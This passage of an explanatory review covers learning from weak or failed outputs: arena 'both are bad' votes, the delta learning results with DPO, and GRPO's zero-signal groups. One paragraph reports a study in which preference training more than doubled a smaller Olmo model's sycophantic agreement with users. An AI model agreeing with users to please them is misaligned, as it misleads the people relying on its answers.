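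For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. The extra rejections therefore replaced votes for a winner. This suggests that many of the rejected pairs differed enough that voters would have picked a winner a few months earlier, although the vote totals cannot prove this for any single pair. When people did choose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and this share showed no trend. Voters' sense of which response was better had therefore stayed about the same even though their standard for an acceptable response had changed.

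The prompts did not seem to cause the rise, which remained when Chen and colleagues compared only easy English prompts. The same voters also became harsher over time. Rejections stayed about as common even as the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would have had an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023, but "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

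Ties on the same website are harder to interpret. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that people call more ties when the two models are closely matched overall. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompt predict a tie better than the closeness of the models' ratings does. These findings can both be true, but the second suggests that a tie doesn't prove two models are equally good.

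Under the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, paid labellers can mark both responses as invalid when both are so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They must state a preference if both responses follow the prompt without a critical error. This rule resembles the one *B-Pref*'s Skip labeller follows.

None of these studies checks whether people rank two rejected responses correctly. There is even less evidence for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as booking a journey through a website. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 1.2% of attempts, and there is an 83% chance that 16 attempts all fail. One attempt may fail at step 3 and another at step 18, so a labeller could in principle rank them. To do so, the labeller would have to read two long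 records of actions and work out where each went wrong, and nobody seems to have published a test of how well people do this.

### Learning from two weak responses

The best evidence against a general rule that poor outputs teach little comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper claims that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one, even if the model already writes better responses than both.

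DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Flaws that both responses share largely cancel out, while differences that regularly separate preferred responses from rejected ones add up over many pairs. Imitation doesn't cancel shared flaws, so a model that copies the better of two weak responses also copies its flaws.

Geng and colleagues first tested this with a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings. The table shows how many headings a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote per response after each kind of training.

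| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings over another with 3 | 6.1 |

Responses in the preference data had at most three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The effect depended on the difference within each pair, since it reversed when the labels were reversed and almost vanished when the two responses had the same number of headings. The 81 headings also show that a pair indicates which direction to go but not how far.

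The main experiment used ordinary prompts and started from a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. Two Qwen models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, each responded to every prompt, and the larger model's response automatically counted as the winner. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time.

Preference training raised the student's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the model that wrote the winning responses averaged 57.5. Training the same student on its original preference data, which came from much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements, gave an average of 63.0. The student still improved to 59.3 when the winning responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 45.8.

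To explain how two bad teachers can help a better student, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple yes-or-no classifier. They describe each model by its *alignment* $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the correct weights. An alignment of 1 means that every answer is right, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The part of this push that points in the correct direction is proportional to

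$$\alpha_{\text{better}} - \alpha_{\text{worse}}.$$

Suppose the better teacher has an alignment of $-0.1$ and is right 47% of the time, while the worse one has an alignment of $-0.4$ and is right 37% of the time. Both are worse than a coin flip, but the difference in alignment is still $+0.3$, and training on it can improve a student with an alignment of 0.6, which is right 70% of the time. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors and does harm if it reinforces the student's own errors. When a model has many weights, two unrelated sets of errors are almost at right angles to each other, so they seldom reinforce each other much. The proof also limits how long training can continue, because a student trained for too long would start to learn the teachers' errors.

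Training can still work if the better teacher sometimes loses. If every pair has an equally large effect and 80.5% of the labels are right, the net effect is 61% of what it would be if all the labels were right, because the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. If only half are right, the effects cancel out on average.

A reliable difference is necessary here but not always enough. Geng and colleagues built 21 sets of pairs from Qwen models of different sizes. The benefit grew with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two sets made the student worse. In both, the winning responses came from the largest model and the losing responses from another large one. The researchers suspect that training made the student less likely to write either response, although both were much better than its own.

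A consistent difference can also teach a model something unwanted. The Olmo team used Geng and colleagues' method after finding that further imitation of a strong model's responses made its model worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during preference training. Pairs of responses from a large and a small model led to a higher rate than pairs that a GPT model had judged.

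### What this means for a near-random policy

Geng and colleagues' results show that poor outputs alone do not make comparisons uninformative. Comparisons teach a reward model little when the outputs are poor and no consistent difference separates the better ones from the worse. If one of two fallen robots regularly slides further to the right and the labeller regularly prefers it, the reward model can learn to value moving right. But if the labeller chooses one robot for its position, the next for lying still and another by guessing, the comparisons mostly cancel out.

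Such a difference is harder to obtain for a near-random policy. Geng and colleagues knew in advance which model would usually write the better response, but there is no such way to tell which of two clips from the same untrained policy is likely to be better. Brown and colleagues' automatic rankings provide this information for robots and games, but they require an agent that has already learned something.

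"Weak" also means different things in the two settings. GPT-4o rated the winning responses in the main experiment 3.98 out of 5 on average, and every student had already learned to follow instructions. The Llama model could already write many headings before training made it write more. By contrast, a policy that has only ever fallen over cannot start walking just because the reward model favours walking.

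### When a program checks the answers

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning from automatic checks. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the model learns from $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets $+0.75$ and each failure gets $-0.25$. If all four fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a 1% success rate, 16 attempts all fail 85% of the time. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), standard GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts for only about 35%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of $-0.86$ between the share of problems with no successful attempt and a model's relative performance, although harder problems or a weaker model could cause both.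 *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found the same dependence on chance success in an agent that uses simple web pages. The agent improved by 22 percentage points on tasks where varied attempts already succeeded more often than its default behaviour. It did not improve on tasks it had mastered, because when all attempts in a group succeed, every $A_i$ is again zero.

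A correct check detects every success, as a synthetic labeller does, but the model still has to produce attempts that differ in reward. A pass-or-fail check can make this harder because it gives the same zero to an agent that stops at step 3 and one that stops at step 18, while a labeller who understood the task could prefer the second.

The proposed remedies resemble those for robots. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends a reward with a range of values, which would distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts how much is shown until some attempts succeed, but this requires a known solution. *EP-GRPO* (2026) covers several other ways to extract a signal from groups with identical rewards, but describes finding one that reflects progress in reasoning without extra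 computation from outside the model as an open challenge.
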